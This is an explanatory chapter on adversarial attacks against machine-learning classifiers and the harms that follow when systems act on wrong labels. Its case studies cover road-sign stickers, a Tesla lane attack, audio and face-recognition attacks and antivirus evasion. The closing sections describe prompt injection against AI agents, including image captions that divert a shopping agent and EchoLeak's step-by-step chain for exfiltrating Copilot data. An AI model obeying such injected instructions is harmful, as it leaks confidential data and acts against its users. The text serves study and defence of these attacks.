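Ben emails Ann about a meeting. His message contains "meeting" twice and "prize" not at all, so it scores −2.5 and reaches her inbox. A rival in the same conversation then adds a signature that contains "prize" twice. Ben sends Ann another message that mentions "meeting" twice, and his mail program automatically quotes the rival's signature underneath. The new message scores

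1.5 × 2 − 1 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5

and the filter rejects it. The rival never touched the filter and influenced Ben's message only indirectly.

Whether this breaches integrity or availability depends on the scheme, and sometimes on how many messages go missing.

| Scheme | One message goes missing | Most genuine mail goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Neither, on a strict reading | Availability |
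| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Availability | Availability |
| Papernot and colleagues | Integrity, and arguably availability | Integrity and availability |
| Biggio and Roli | Depends on what counts as normal operation | Availability |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Integrity in their list, neither by their definitions | Integrity in their list, neither by their definitions |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity | Integrity, and arguably availability |

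Under the 2006 scheme, rejecting one harmless message isn't an integrity attack, because no hostile input got through, or an availability attack, because one error doesn't make the system unusable. The 2010 scheme counts the rejection of a harmless message as an availability problem, even if the attacker targets only one.

Biggio and Roli's definition classes an attack that makes the filter reject most genuine mail as an attack on availability. But their table of known attacks contains no availability attack by someone who controls only the inputs to a trained model. The gap may reflect what researchers had studied. Barreno and colleagues had already noted in 2010 that such attacks on learning components were not common. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service, but can't influence training, has better ways of doing it.

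Vassilev and colleagues also list evasion only under integrity. But by their definition, an attacker who got most of Ann's mail rejected would cause an availability breakdown by disrupting her reliable access to the service. Their index does put some attacks under more than one heading, such as model poisoning, which appears under both integrity and availability.

Most of these disagreements come from not separating the component from the system. The filter is still running and answered promptly, but it gave the wrong label, so it has kept its availability and lost its output integrity. It is also correct to say that the mail service has lost some of its availability, because Ann can't read Ben's message.

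Papernot and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction when they write that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" but makes sense for the whole system. Their claim is slightly too strong, because some attacks reduce a model's own availability by making it slow to respond, though those attacks don't depend on a wrong label.

Barreno and colleagues made a related distinction in 2006, using "attack" only for actions against a learning system and "intrusion" for actions against the computers it protects. Their definition of integrity blurs this distinction because it depends on which intrusions the detector lets through.

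### From the wrong label to the harm

A misclassification attack can be analysed in two steps, which the rest of the discussion follows:

1. **The component.** Can an attacker with the assumed access and perturbation budget make the model give a wrong label, or a misleading confidence score? If so, its output has lost integrity.
2. **The system.** What does the system do with that output? Depending on the answer, it may lose confidentiality, integrity, availability, several of these or none.

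The model and the attack are enough to answer the first question. The second also requires knowing how the system is built, who uses it and what else would catch the error. The same wrong label on Ben's message can have quite different results:

- If the service deletes spam at once, Ann loses access to the message, which is a loss of availability.
- If it sends spam to an outside company for analysis, strangers may read a private message, which is a loss of confidentiality.
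- If it adds the senders of spam to a shared blocklist, the list now contains a false entry about Ben, which is a loss of integrity. Other services that use the list may then reject his mail too.
- If it only puts a warning above the message, Ann can ignore the warning and read on, and the system has lost very little.

In all four cases, the model, the input and the label are the same. A researcher who has tested only the model can therefore report that its output lacks integrity, but can't say which of these harms will follow.

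A system can also lose availability when its classifier makes no errors. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who forges a victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing. Automatic replies and angry answers then flood the victim's inbox. Even if the filter correctly labels them all as not spam, the victim can't find the messages that matter. Since no label is wrong, this isn't a misclassification attack, and the two steps don't apply to it.

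### Why keep the triad?

The main argument for the triad is that people outside machine learning already know it. Siva Kumar and colleagues worked on their catalogue with security and machine learning teams at Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments. They often saw software developers and lawyers compare an unfamiliar machine learning failure to a traditional software attack, such as data theft. If people make such comparisons anyway, familiar headings are a reasonable place to start.

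By Microsoft's own account, the catalogue led it to change its software development process so that engineers who build machine learning systems look for threats before release. The company also gave staff who respond to security incidents a standard way to classify the flaws, and a rating guide that lists them alongside traditional ones. This account shows that Microsoft adopted the scheme, but a fall in the number of flaws or incidents would be stronger evidence of its practical effect. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual method for rating the severity of software flaws, also uses the triad, with a separate impact score for each of the three properties.

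Spring and colleagues argue more broadly for a shared language, so that machine learning engineers, software architects and security staff can exchange what they know despite their different vocabularies and goals. Even the term "threat model" can cause confusion. Researchers in adversarial machine learning use it for a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, while security staff use it for findings about what attackers do or have done.

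The same thing can happen with "integrity". A lawyer who hears that an attack breached a system's integrity may reasonably assume that somebody broke in, yet Siva Kumar and colleagues say that 7 of their 11 attacks violate no traditional access rule. They cite a 2018 paper by Calo and colleagues, *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, whose title sums up the legal problem. The shared words are useful only if whoever reports an attack also specifies whether the input, the parameters or the output lost its integrity.

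### What fits badly

Spring and colleagues have reservations about the triad even for ordinary software, because it rests on a metaphor of physical goods and fortifications that breaks down for information systems. The metaphor is especially poor for a classifier that accepts inputs from the public. A wall keeps intruders out, but a spammer's message arrives by the same route as everyone else's mail, and a spam filter has to read it to classify it.

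They also note that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, distinguishes system integrity from data integrity. Roughly, data integrity means that nobody has improperly changed the data, and system integrity means that the system can do its job without interference. This distinction would have helped with the problematic definition above, because a misclassification attack may leave the stored data and parameters untouched while stopping the system from doing its job properly. Spring and his co-authors suggest that machine learning failures may put enough extra pressure on the basic triad to justify a more detailed scheme of this kind.

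The standards body's longer list also includes non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. The triad has no heading for this kind of accountability. A mail service with reliable records may be able to prove that a particular account sent a message that fooled its filter. The sender can still claim that the wording was innocent and the filter made a mistake, because non-repudiation does not establish intent.

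A more serious gap is safety, because the triad has no category for injury. A wrong label that makes a music service play the wrong song and one that makes a car change lanes into traffic both count as losses of integrity. The triad is also of little help when nobody is attacking. Siva Kumar and colleagues list six kinds of unintended failure, including classifiers that fail on tilted or noisy pictures, but they assign parts of the triad only to deliberate attacks.

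Noise in a camera image could make a car miss a pedestrian whether it came from an attacker or from a faulty sensor. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for people who develop or audit AI, has six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It lists robustness under reliability, not safety and security. This makes sense for an auditor who wants to know whether the car will detect the pedestrian. It is less suitable for a security team, which also has to consider that an attacker will search for the noise that works best.

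A wider list has a drawback too, since a security team can't be responsible for every way a system might be bad. Spring and colleagues leave fairness, equity and stability out of their discussion of vulnerabilities, although they accept that a good system needs them. That seems a sensible division of work, provided somebody else checks those properties.

Misuse also fits the three categories poorly. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe how researchers used a specially made input to turn a classifier trained on ImageNet into a program that counts squares. In a hypothetical version, a spammer uses a photo service's classifier to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated accounts. Their catalogue puts this under both integrity and availability, but the spammer may learn no secrets, and the photo service may work just as well for everyone else. It seems more natural to object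 that the spammer is using the classifier for a purpose its owner never agreed to.

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has a separate heading, "misuse violations", for attacks that get around the blocks developers often put on harmful uses of generative models, the kind that produce text or images. It lists one attack under this heading, prompt injection, in which the attacker writes text that overrides the instructions a model is supposed to follow. It also lists prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. This is reasonable, because the harm depends on what the injected text asks for and what the model is connected to, but a defender can no longer tell from an attack's name which kind of harm to expect.

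## What harm follows when a system acts on the wrong label?

A wrong label causes harm only when a person or machine acts on it. The harm depends on what the action is, how soon it follows and whether anyone can undo it. If a photo album files a picture of a dog under "cats", its owner can move the picture a month later, but a car that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign may reach the junction within seconds and cause an irreversible collision.

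The expected harm of one attempted attack is

expected harm = P(reach) × P(wrong label) × P(action) × loss

where

- P(reach) is the chance that the attacker's input gets to the model;
- P(wrong label) is the chance that the model then gives a label that suits the attacker;
- P(action) is the chance that the system or its user acts on that label before anyone corrects it;
- the loss is the average cost of that action, after any repair or refund.

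Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A slow system leaves more time for correction, which lowers P(action). An action that people can reverse causes a smaller loss. Most published experiments measure only P(wrong label), so an attack with a 90% success rate could do almost any amount of harm.

### A photo album and a car

Suppose one attacker emails someone an altered picture, hoping their photo album will misfile it, and another plans to put stickers on a road sign to make a passing car misclassify it. The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

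| Factor (illustrative) | Photo album | Car |
|---|---|---|
| P(reach) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| P(wrong label) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| P(action) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Loss | $0.10 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected harm | $0.045 | $50 |

The attack on the album leads to a wrong action in 45% of attempts, and the attack on the car in only 0.001%. The expected harm is still about 1,100 times as high for the car.

The expected harm depends as much on the guess about the driver as on the guess about the model. A P(action) of 0.01 means that drivers correct 99% of the car's mistakes in time. If they correct only 90%, the expected harm rises from $50 to $500, and the manufacturer would need a classifier ten times harder to fool to offset the increase.

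The formula covers a single attempt on a single system. A sticker on a road sign can affect every passing car until somebody removes it, and cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake. An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A guaranteed loss of $50 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal crash may have the same expected harm, but few people would regard them as equally bad. Classifiers also make mistakes without any attacker, so the harm due to the attack is only the increase over what ordinary inputs would have caused.

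### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known experiment on road signs is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and they measured only the probability of a wrong label. Like Athalye and colleagues with their printed turtle, they searched for one pattern that worked on average over many views, including both real photographs of signs and simulated changes.

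They first let the search alter any part of the sign but penalised the total change, which concentrated the changes where the classifier was most sensitive. They then confined the pattern to those areas, shaped it like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The stickers were easy to see, but graffiti on road signs is so common that few people would find them suspicious.

The team built two classifiers. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy, and the other recognised German signs, plus the American stop sign, with 95.7% accuracy. The team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed some of the signs with a smartphone on a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the chosen speed limit.

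| Classifier | Alteration | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers that look like written graffiti | 66.67% | No test |
| American signs | Black and white blocks | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Black and white blocks | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to label a sign by majority vote over several frames, and these stickers would probably still cause the wrong label. But the researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they varied the cropping at random, the black and white blocks produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. No car acted on any of these labels, so the results can't show whether a car would have driven through the junction.

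### A Tesla in the wrong lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a test, cited by CERT/CC, in which a car acted on a wrong label. The car was a Model S, whose Autopilot software helps keep it in its lane. The researchers first drew three tiny squares on an image from the car's camera, and the software identified them as a lane with high confidence, according to a passage from the paper quoted on a mailing list. They then put stickers on a road, and the car moved into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab argues that a false lane can be more dangerous than a missed one because it can lead the car in a direction the attacker has chosen.

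The researchers had reverse-engineered the software of their own test car. An attacker who had done the same would not need to break into the victim's car, because the stickers go on the road.

The lab also attacked the windscreen wipers of the same car. A neural network uses camera images of the windscreen to output a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be wet. An altered image on a television in front of the windscreen turned the wipers on in dry weather. Tesla replied that this was not a safety issue and that drivers could switch to manual control, which seems fair. Both attacks fooled a neural network that relied on cameras, and the harm differed almost entirely because of what the car did next.

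Tesla also dismissed the lane attack as "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be prepared to. Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's statement with its findings. In the formula's terms, Tesla was claiming that P(action) is low. That may be true of an attentive driver, but the statement includes no figure for how often drivers react in time. A driver who trusts the lane-keeping may take a second or two to notice the mistake, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres every second.

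CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* confused this attack with a different one. In its opening, it attributed the lane change to a flaw in Tesla's firmware that let outsiders steer the car remotely. The lab had also steered the car with a gamepad, but only after breaking into the Autopilot computer. Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack with updates in 2017 and 2018. That fix would not change how the software interprets stickers on a road.

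### Published attacks on cars from the showroom

Attacks on road sign recognition are much less successful against commercial cars than against research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, written for the 2025 NDSS security symposium, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks, including a later version of the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two substitute models. They then drove the cars at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine. An attack counted as a success if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

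Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute. The attacks succeeded in two of them (6.67%). The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

The average does not show that each combination either worked in all three attempts or failed in all three. Both successful combinations targeted the same car's stop sign recognition. One used the attack based on Eykholt and colleagues' method, for which the original transfer rate was only 18.9%. An attacker who knew which car the victim drove, and had tested the stickers on another of the same model, could have been fairly confident of success.

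These attacks hide a sign, whereas the stickers in the 2017 experiment changed its label. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Some of the alterations were designed specifically for speed limit signs. This result doesn't contradict the later study, because an attack can work reliably on one system and fail on most others.

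The failures probably occur partly because many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign and discarded it only after passing its position. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes a false sign appear only has to work once.

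Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in each stretch with probability p. Then, in a simplified version of the paper's formulas,

P(real sign stays hidden) = pᵐ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the car misses the real sign 3.1% of the time and reports the false one 96.9% of the time. Averaging over the frames would give 50% for both attacks.

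Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to measurements of printed stop signs. When the attacker had full access to the research models, the three attacks hid the sign in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames on average, but the estimated chance of keeping it hidden for the whole approach was 5.2% to 45.1%. For attacks that had to transfer to another model, the overall average fell from 39.1% of frames to 12.6% for the whole approach.

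Storage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that failed twice did store them. The formulas also treat the stretches as independent, but an attack that works in one may well work in the next, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formulas imply.

The study did not test swapped labels, which are a more complicated case. If the car keeps the first sign it detects, the attack has to work from far away. If each new detection replaces the previous one, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work in the last stretch before the car passes it.

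Even the two successful attacks might have caused little harm on a real road. They removed a symbol from a display, but the driver could still see the stop sign through the windscreen. The same error would be more serious in a car that relied on sign recognition to decide when to brake.

### Choosing what a transcript contains

An attacker who targets speech recognition usually needs a particular wrong output, because an error like "sentense" for "sentence" gains the attacker nothing. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that a speech recognition system transcribed them as any phrase the researchers chose.

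They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank. A decoder then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks to get the text. Several sequences can therefore produce the same word. With three frames, and "–" for a blank, there are five ways to get "no":

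nno, noo, n–o, –no, no–

The loss for a phrase is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all such sequences. If each of these five had a probability of 0.1, the total would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. Carlini and Wagner used this loss in much the same search as in their attack on images. Each time they found a change that worked, they lowered a limit on its loudness, until the search failed. They measured loudness in decibels relative to the original recording:

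20 × log₁₀( largest value in the added sound / largest value in the recording )

The attack succeeded for all 1,000 pairs of recording and target phrase, where success meant an exact transcription of the phrase. The added sound averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, so its peak was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. Loudness varied widely, though, and at the loud end of the range covering 95% of cases (−15 dB), the added sound reached about 18% of the recording's peak. Each altered recording took about an hour to make on one graphics card, or a few minutes when the researchers made ten at once.

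The method also made the system transcribe classical music as speech, with changes to the audio that averaged −20 dB. Hiding speech was easier, and a change quieter than −45 dB could make the system return an empty transcript for any phrase. An empty transcript might be more useful to an attacker than a false sentence, for example if a company relies on transcripts to find banned content in recordings.

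The attack needed full access to the model, and it stopped working when the researchers played the recording through a loudspeaker and picked it up with a microphone. An attacker could therefore upload an altered file to a transcription service, but could not use this method to command a voice assistant across a room. Adding a little random noise to the file could also undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner made versions that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but these were roughly 10 and 15 dB louder, respectively.

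Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, acknowledge that people could easily hear the changes in earlier attacks of this kind. They hid their changes behind louder sounds in the recording, which mask quieter ones, and the system still transcribed the chosen sentence every time. They also made recordings that still worked after simulated room distortion. This was progress towards an attack played through the air, though a simulation is easier to prepare for than an actual room.

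A false transcript does little harm if somebody compares it with the recording, because the original words are still audible. It does more harm if the service deletes the recording, or if software acts on the text before anyone reads it. Mishearing a command is also more dangerous for a voice assistant that can unlock the front door than for one that only looks up the weather.

### Malware with nobody watching

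An antivirus program usually acts on its labels without human review. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes a flaw in a product that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Researchers at Skylight Cyber studied which features influenced the network and found that adding certain text to the end of a malicious file often made the network label it as harmless. The malware still worked with the added text, so an attacker did not need to know how to rewrite programs.

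The researchers reported that about 85% of the malicious files they tried got past the filter, while Cylance put the rate at 50% in its own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with four different malicious programs has a 94% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each program's chance is independent of the others.

If an antivirus program is the only check, the computer will almost certainly run malware that the program mislabels as safe. The loss can be large and hard to reverse, since removing the malware does not retrieve files it has already copied to a stranger.

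Cylance sent out an automatic update three days after the researchers published their work. The company said it had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and fully fixed the vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the specific text that the researchers had used, but thought that the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for similar attacks. It based this on attacks on neural networks for images and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files were equally easy to manipulate.

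### Medical images and payment

In medicine, the person who supplies the input may profit from the wrong label. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson et al., *Science*, 2019) makes this argument, mainly about billing. Insurers decide what to pay partly on the basis of records that doctors and hospitals supply, and some providers already adjust those records to earn more. If an insurer relied on a classifier to confirm that a picture justified an operation, a dishonest clinic could alter the picture until the classifier gave the label it needed. The paper illustrates the technique with a photograph of a harmless mole that a classifier labels as malignant after a small change.

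P(reach) is close to 1 here, since the clinic routinely submits pictures to the insurer. The loss depends on whether anyone besides the insurer relies on the label. If the clinic only bills for an operation without performing it, the insurer loses money that it can reclaim if the fraud is discovered. But if a surgeon removes healthy tissue because of the same label, a refund cannot undo the harm to the patient.

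A dishonest clinic has simpler options, such as sending in a different patient's photograph, but the altered picture shows the right patient, so it might survive a quick check by a human auditor. Finlayson and colleagues warned about incentives and did not report a case in which a clinic had done this.

### How a wrong reading becomes a click

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as shopping on a website. The model's output is an instruction that another program follows, so a misread picture can lead directly to a purchase. Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, showed how this can happen when a seller alters only the picture of their own product. For example:

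1. A user asks the agent to put the planter with the most plants in the shopping cart.
2. A program takes a screenshot of the shop's page and numbers every button and picture on it.
3. A small model, the captioner, writes a description of each picture. It describes the altered picture as showing many more plants than it does.
4. A larger model, such as GPT-4V, receives the request, the screenshot and the captions. It concludes that the seller's product is the best match and outputs an instruction to click on button 30.
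5. The browser clicks on button 30, and the product goes into the cart.

Only the third step goes wrong. The larger model reasons sensibly from a false caption, and the browser follows a valid instruction. The seller doesn't need to know where the product will appear on the page or what number its button will have, because the agent works that out.

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks for agents on copies of a shopping site, a classified advertisements site and a forum. They computed the image changes with full access to the captioner, an open model, and changed each pixel by at most 16 levels. Attacks meant to give the agent a false impression of the page succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-4V, which completed 82% of its users' requests when it was not attacked. The same kind of attack succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58% against Claude 3 Opus, almost as often as these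 less capable agents completed ordinary requests.

The researchers also made the captioner write captions containing instructions for the agent to do something else, such as leave a comment. This diverted the GPT-4V agent from its user's goal in over 57% of tasks. The attack is a form of prompt injection in which the injected text comes from a picture.

After the captioner was removed, the attack had to rely on transfer from open CLIP models, and its success rate fell to 21%. The share of ordinary steps that the agent got right also fell, from 89% to 65%, mainly because it struggled with pages full of small pictures. When GPT-4V wrote its own captions instead, the attack succeeded 43% of the time.

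Each test began on the page that contained the altered picture, whereas a seller on a real site would first have to get the agent there. The tests also used only tasks that the best agent could complete, although it completed just 17% of the full collection. This was a sensible way to separate the effect of the attack from the agent's ordinary failures. The 75% rate is therefore an estimate of P(wrong label) × P(action) in favourable conditions.

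### An agent that buys the wrong sweater

In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small online shop and gave an agent requests such as "buy a sweater". The agent took screenshots of the shop and sent them to a vision-language model, which returned the next action in a fixed format. A browser program then carried out the action. This cycle repeated until the agent bought something or reached its step limit.

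He tested two small open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with altered product pictures and a budget of 16 levels. Two of the three attacks, the iterative gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, used the victim model's gradients. The third used four CLIP models as substitutes. He ran 630 trials of each combination.

Paredes La Torre reports attack success rates of 52.6%, 53.8% and 66.9% on LLaVA. He defines success as the model buying the wrong product that the attacker intended. But each figure is exactly 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so it seems to include every kind of failure, such as buying some other product or nothing. It also includes ordinary mistakes, since LLaVA failed in 9.8% of trials without an attack and Qwen in 1.7%. The drop in correct purchases is a better measure of the attacks' effect.

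| Attack | LLaVA: reported success | LLaVA: drop in correct purchases | Qwen: reported success | Qwen: drop in correct purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 52.6% | 42.8 points | 6.5% | 4.8 points |
| Projected gradient descent | 53.8% | 44.0 points | 7.7% | 6.0 points |
| CLIP substitutes | 66.9% | 57.1 points | 15.5% | 13.8 points |

The attack with CLIP substitutes did the most damage to both models, but it didn't target a particular product. It only pushed the picture's embedding as far as possible from the original's. The high rate therefore shows that the attack disrupted the agent, but is weak evidence that a seller could use it to win a sale. LLaVA-v1.5 also uses a CLIP model to process pictures, which probably helps explain why the attack worked so well on it.

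Paredes La Torre attributes Qwen's better results to differences in design, but the results may be partly due to weak attacks. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* showed in 2025 that an attacker with full access could make the older Qwen2-VL give chosen replies in most attempts, with the same or a smaller budget. In the shopping test, the altered picture also had to work within a screenshot that showed several items. Wu and colleagues found that the picture size at which they computed their changes strongly affected whether the attack worked, so a better-prepared attacker might have done more damage to Qwen.

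The same failure rate can do much more harm in one agent than in another. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack causes 13.8 extra failures in every 100 tasks. If each failure makes a shopper return a sweater, at a cost of $5 in postage and time, the total is $69 per 100 tasks. If each failure makes an accounting agent pay a false invoice for $2,000 that can't be recovered, the total is $27,600.

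## How can a wrong label expose confidential information?

A wrong label can let people read information they have no right to see. This happens most directly when a classifier controls access, as when a phone with face recognition misclassifies a stranger as its owner and unlocks. A classifier used as a filter can also let a confidential document leave or a hostile message arrive. Finally, an attacker can learn whether a person's record was in a model's training data by measuring how hard it is to make the model misclassify that record.

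### Glasses that impersonate someone

An attacker usually needs impersonation to get through a face recognition lock. This targeted attack makes the system recognise the attacker as a particular person. Dodging, the untargeted version, makes the system fail to recognise the attacker, which can defeat surveillance but rarely opens a lock.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, tested both with printed eyeglass frames like those in CERT/CC's example. They had full access to the networks they attacked. To build these networks, they kept the first 37 layers of an existing network that recognised 2,622 celebrities and trained new final layers, once for a list of 10 people and once for a list of 143. Three of the researchers, who were on both lists, wore the glasses.

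To find a pattern r for the frames that would make the network choose the target t, they solved

minimise over r: Σ L( f(θ, x + r), t ) + κ₁ TV(r) + κ₂ NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs of the attacker, so that one pattern works across small changes in pose. TV is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and a camera would blur these differences. NPS is large for colours that the printer can't reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms. The frames covered about 6% of the picture, and printing a pair cost about $0.22.

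Without the glasses, both networks recognised all three researchers every time. The table shows how often the glasses made each network output the target's name. In the last column, a result counts as a success only if the smaller network gave that name a probability above 0.85, or the larger one above 0.90.

| Network | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
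| 10 people | Second author | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | First author | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Sharif and colleagues note that even a 16% success rate might be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. Five independent attempts at 16.13% would succeed at least once 58% of the time. But thresholds cut both of the low rates to zero, so repeated attempts would probably not have helped in those cases. Each threshold would also turn away about 8% of legitimate attempts.

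The photographs were taken in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression. These conditions are more like those at a door inside an office than those in front of a street camera. Six pairings are also too few to show how often a burglar could impersonate a given victim, and the results suggest that success depends heavily on the pair.

The researchers also used query access alone to attack Face++, a commercial service they had trained on the same ten people. The service returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. However, they altered only digital pictures and never printed these glasses.

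### Is there a live person at the camera?

Many face locks turn the face into an embedding and open if it is similar enough to the owner's stored embedding, rather than choosing from a list of names. Some add a liveness check, a second classifier that separates real faces from photographs, screens and masks. A mask of the owner has to pass both the comparison and the liveness check. A 3D model of the owner's face could do this with Apple's Face ID (CVE-2019-8760). Someone wearing adversarial glasses is a live person, so a liveness check may correctly let them through.

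Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tried to fool both kinds of check with a theatre trick from the 19th century. They put a sheet of glass at an angle between the camera and the attacker's face, so that it reflected a picture of the target from a tablet. The camera then receives

captured image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × target's picture

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% here. If the tablet is ten times as bright as the face, the two contribute almost equally (0.90 and 0.91). The attacker doesn't need to compute anything or know which model the lock uses.

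The headline success rate of up to 32.75% counts a match with anyone other than the attacker. For ArcFace, the face matcher that produced that figure, 25.34% of the video frames matched a third person who was in neither picture, and only 6.73% matched the target. Being matched to a third person might get the attacker through an office door that admits any employee, but it won't unlock the target's phone. Across five open matchers, between 0.5% and 9.3% of frames matched the target at a setting that would accept 5% of strangers without any attack. At a stricter setting that would accept 1% of strangers, the range was 0% to 7.3%.

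A lock that checks many frames gives the attacker more chances to get a match. At the looser setting, for two of the matchers, 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one frame that matched the target.

The liveness results are much weaker evidence. Three liveness detectors accepted about 80% to 96% of frames from the stronger attacks as live, but the test used photographs on a laptop screen in place of living attackers. The detectors accepted 90% to 95% of these photographs even without the reflection. A liveness check is supposed to reject a face on a screen, so these detectors were already failing without the attack. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that living subjects would not have changed their conclusions, but that seems hard to justify for the liveness results.

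Other physical attacks are more sophisticated but less convenient. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes earlier work on a 3D-printed mask that can evade both recognition and liveness checks, but notes that such attacks often require special equipment or a separate calculation for each person. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) tests patterns shown on an ordinary smartphone and reports that they worked against a commercial camera, but only for dodging.

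Voice locks often combine two checks. In the system studied in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025), the caller has to sound like the account holder, and the recording has to pass as live speech. The attacker clones the victim's voice from as little as 10 seconds of speech, taken from social media, for example. They then alter the cloned recording and resubmit it, using the system's answers to make it pass as live while still sounding like the victim.

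*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports an 82% success rate for the attack against the combined checks. The checks' errors can't be assumed to be independent when an attacker adjusts one recording against both. If they were independent, two checks that each let through 30% of attacks would together let through only 9%. The attack relies on repeated attempts, so locking an account after a few failures should make it considerably harder to enter.

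### A confidential document that looks harmless

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing messages and files for confidential content and blocks what it finds. Suppose a company's filter weighs words the way the small mail filter does, and blocks a list of executives' pay because it contains the word "salary". A dishonest employee keeps adding the word "lunch" at the bottom until the filter labels the list harmless and lets it out of the company.

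The employee uses the same trick as the spammer, but works inside the company and could already read the document. The wrong label exposes it to people outside. If the filter notifies senders whenever it blocks a message, the employee also has query access, though a string of blocked emails may attract attention. The employee could also bypass the filter by photographing the screen, just as Gilmer's attacker could cover the stop sign with a bag.

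### EchoLeak

A filter on incoming messages can also cause a leak if the message it misses contains instructions for software that can read confidential files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, can search an employee's email and documents to answer questions. Microsoft had given it a classifier to detect prompt injection. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way past it, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

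1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions for Copilot read like an ordinary request to a colleague, and the classifier fails to flag them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and gives them all to the language model together.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer.
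4. A filter that should remove links to outside sites misses this one because of its format.
5. The program that displays the answer loads the image automatically, which sends out the address and the text inside it.
6. The program accepts images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service fetches outside addresses on request, and it passes the text to the attacker's server.

Only the first step is a misclassification attack. The leak also required Copilot to mix outside mail with internal data, an incomplete link filter, automatic image loading and an approved service that would forward requests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024, in which an injected email put private data into a link. The victim had to click the link. EchoLeak needed no click, although someone still had to ask Copilot a question.

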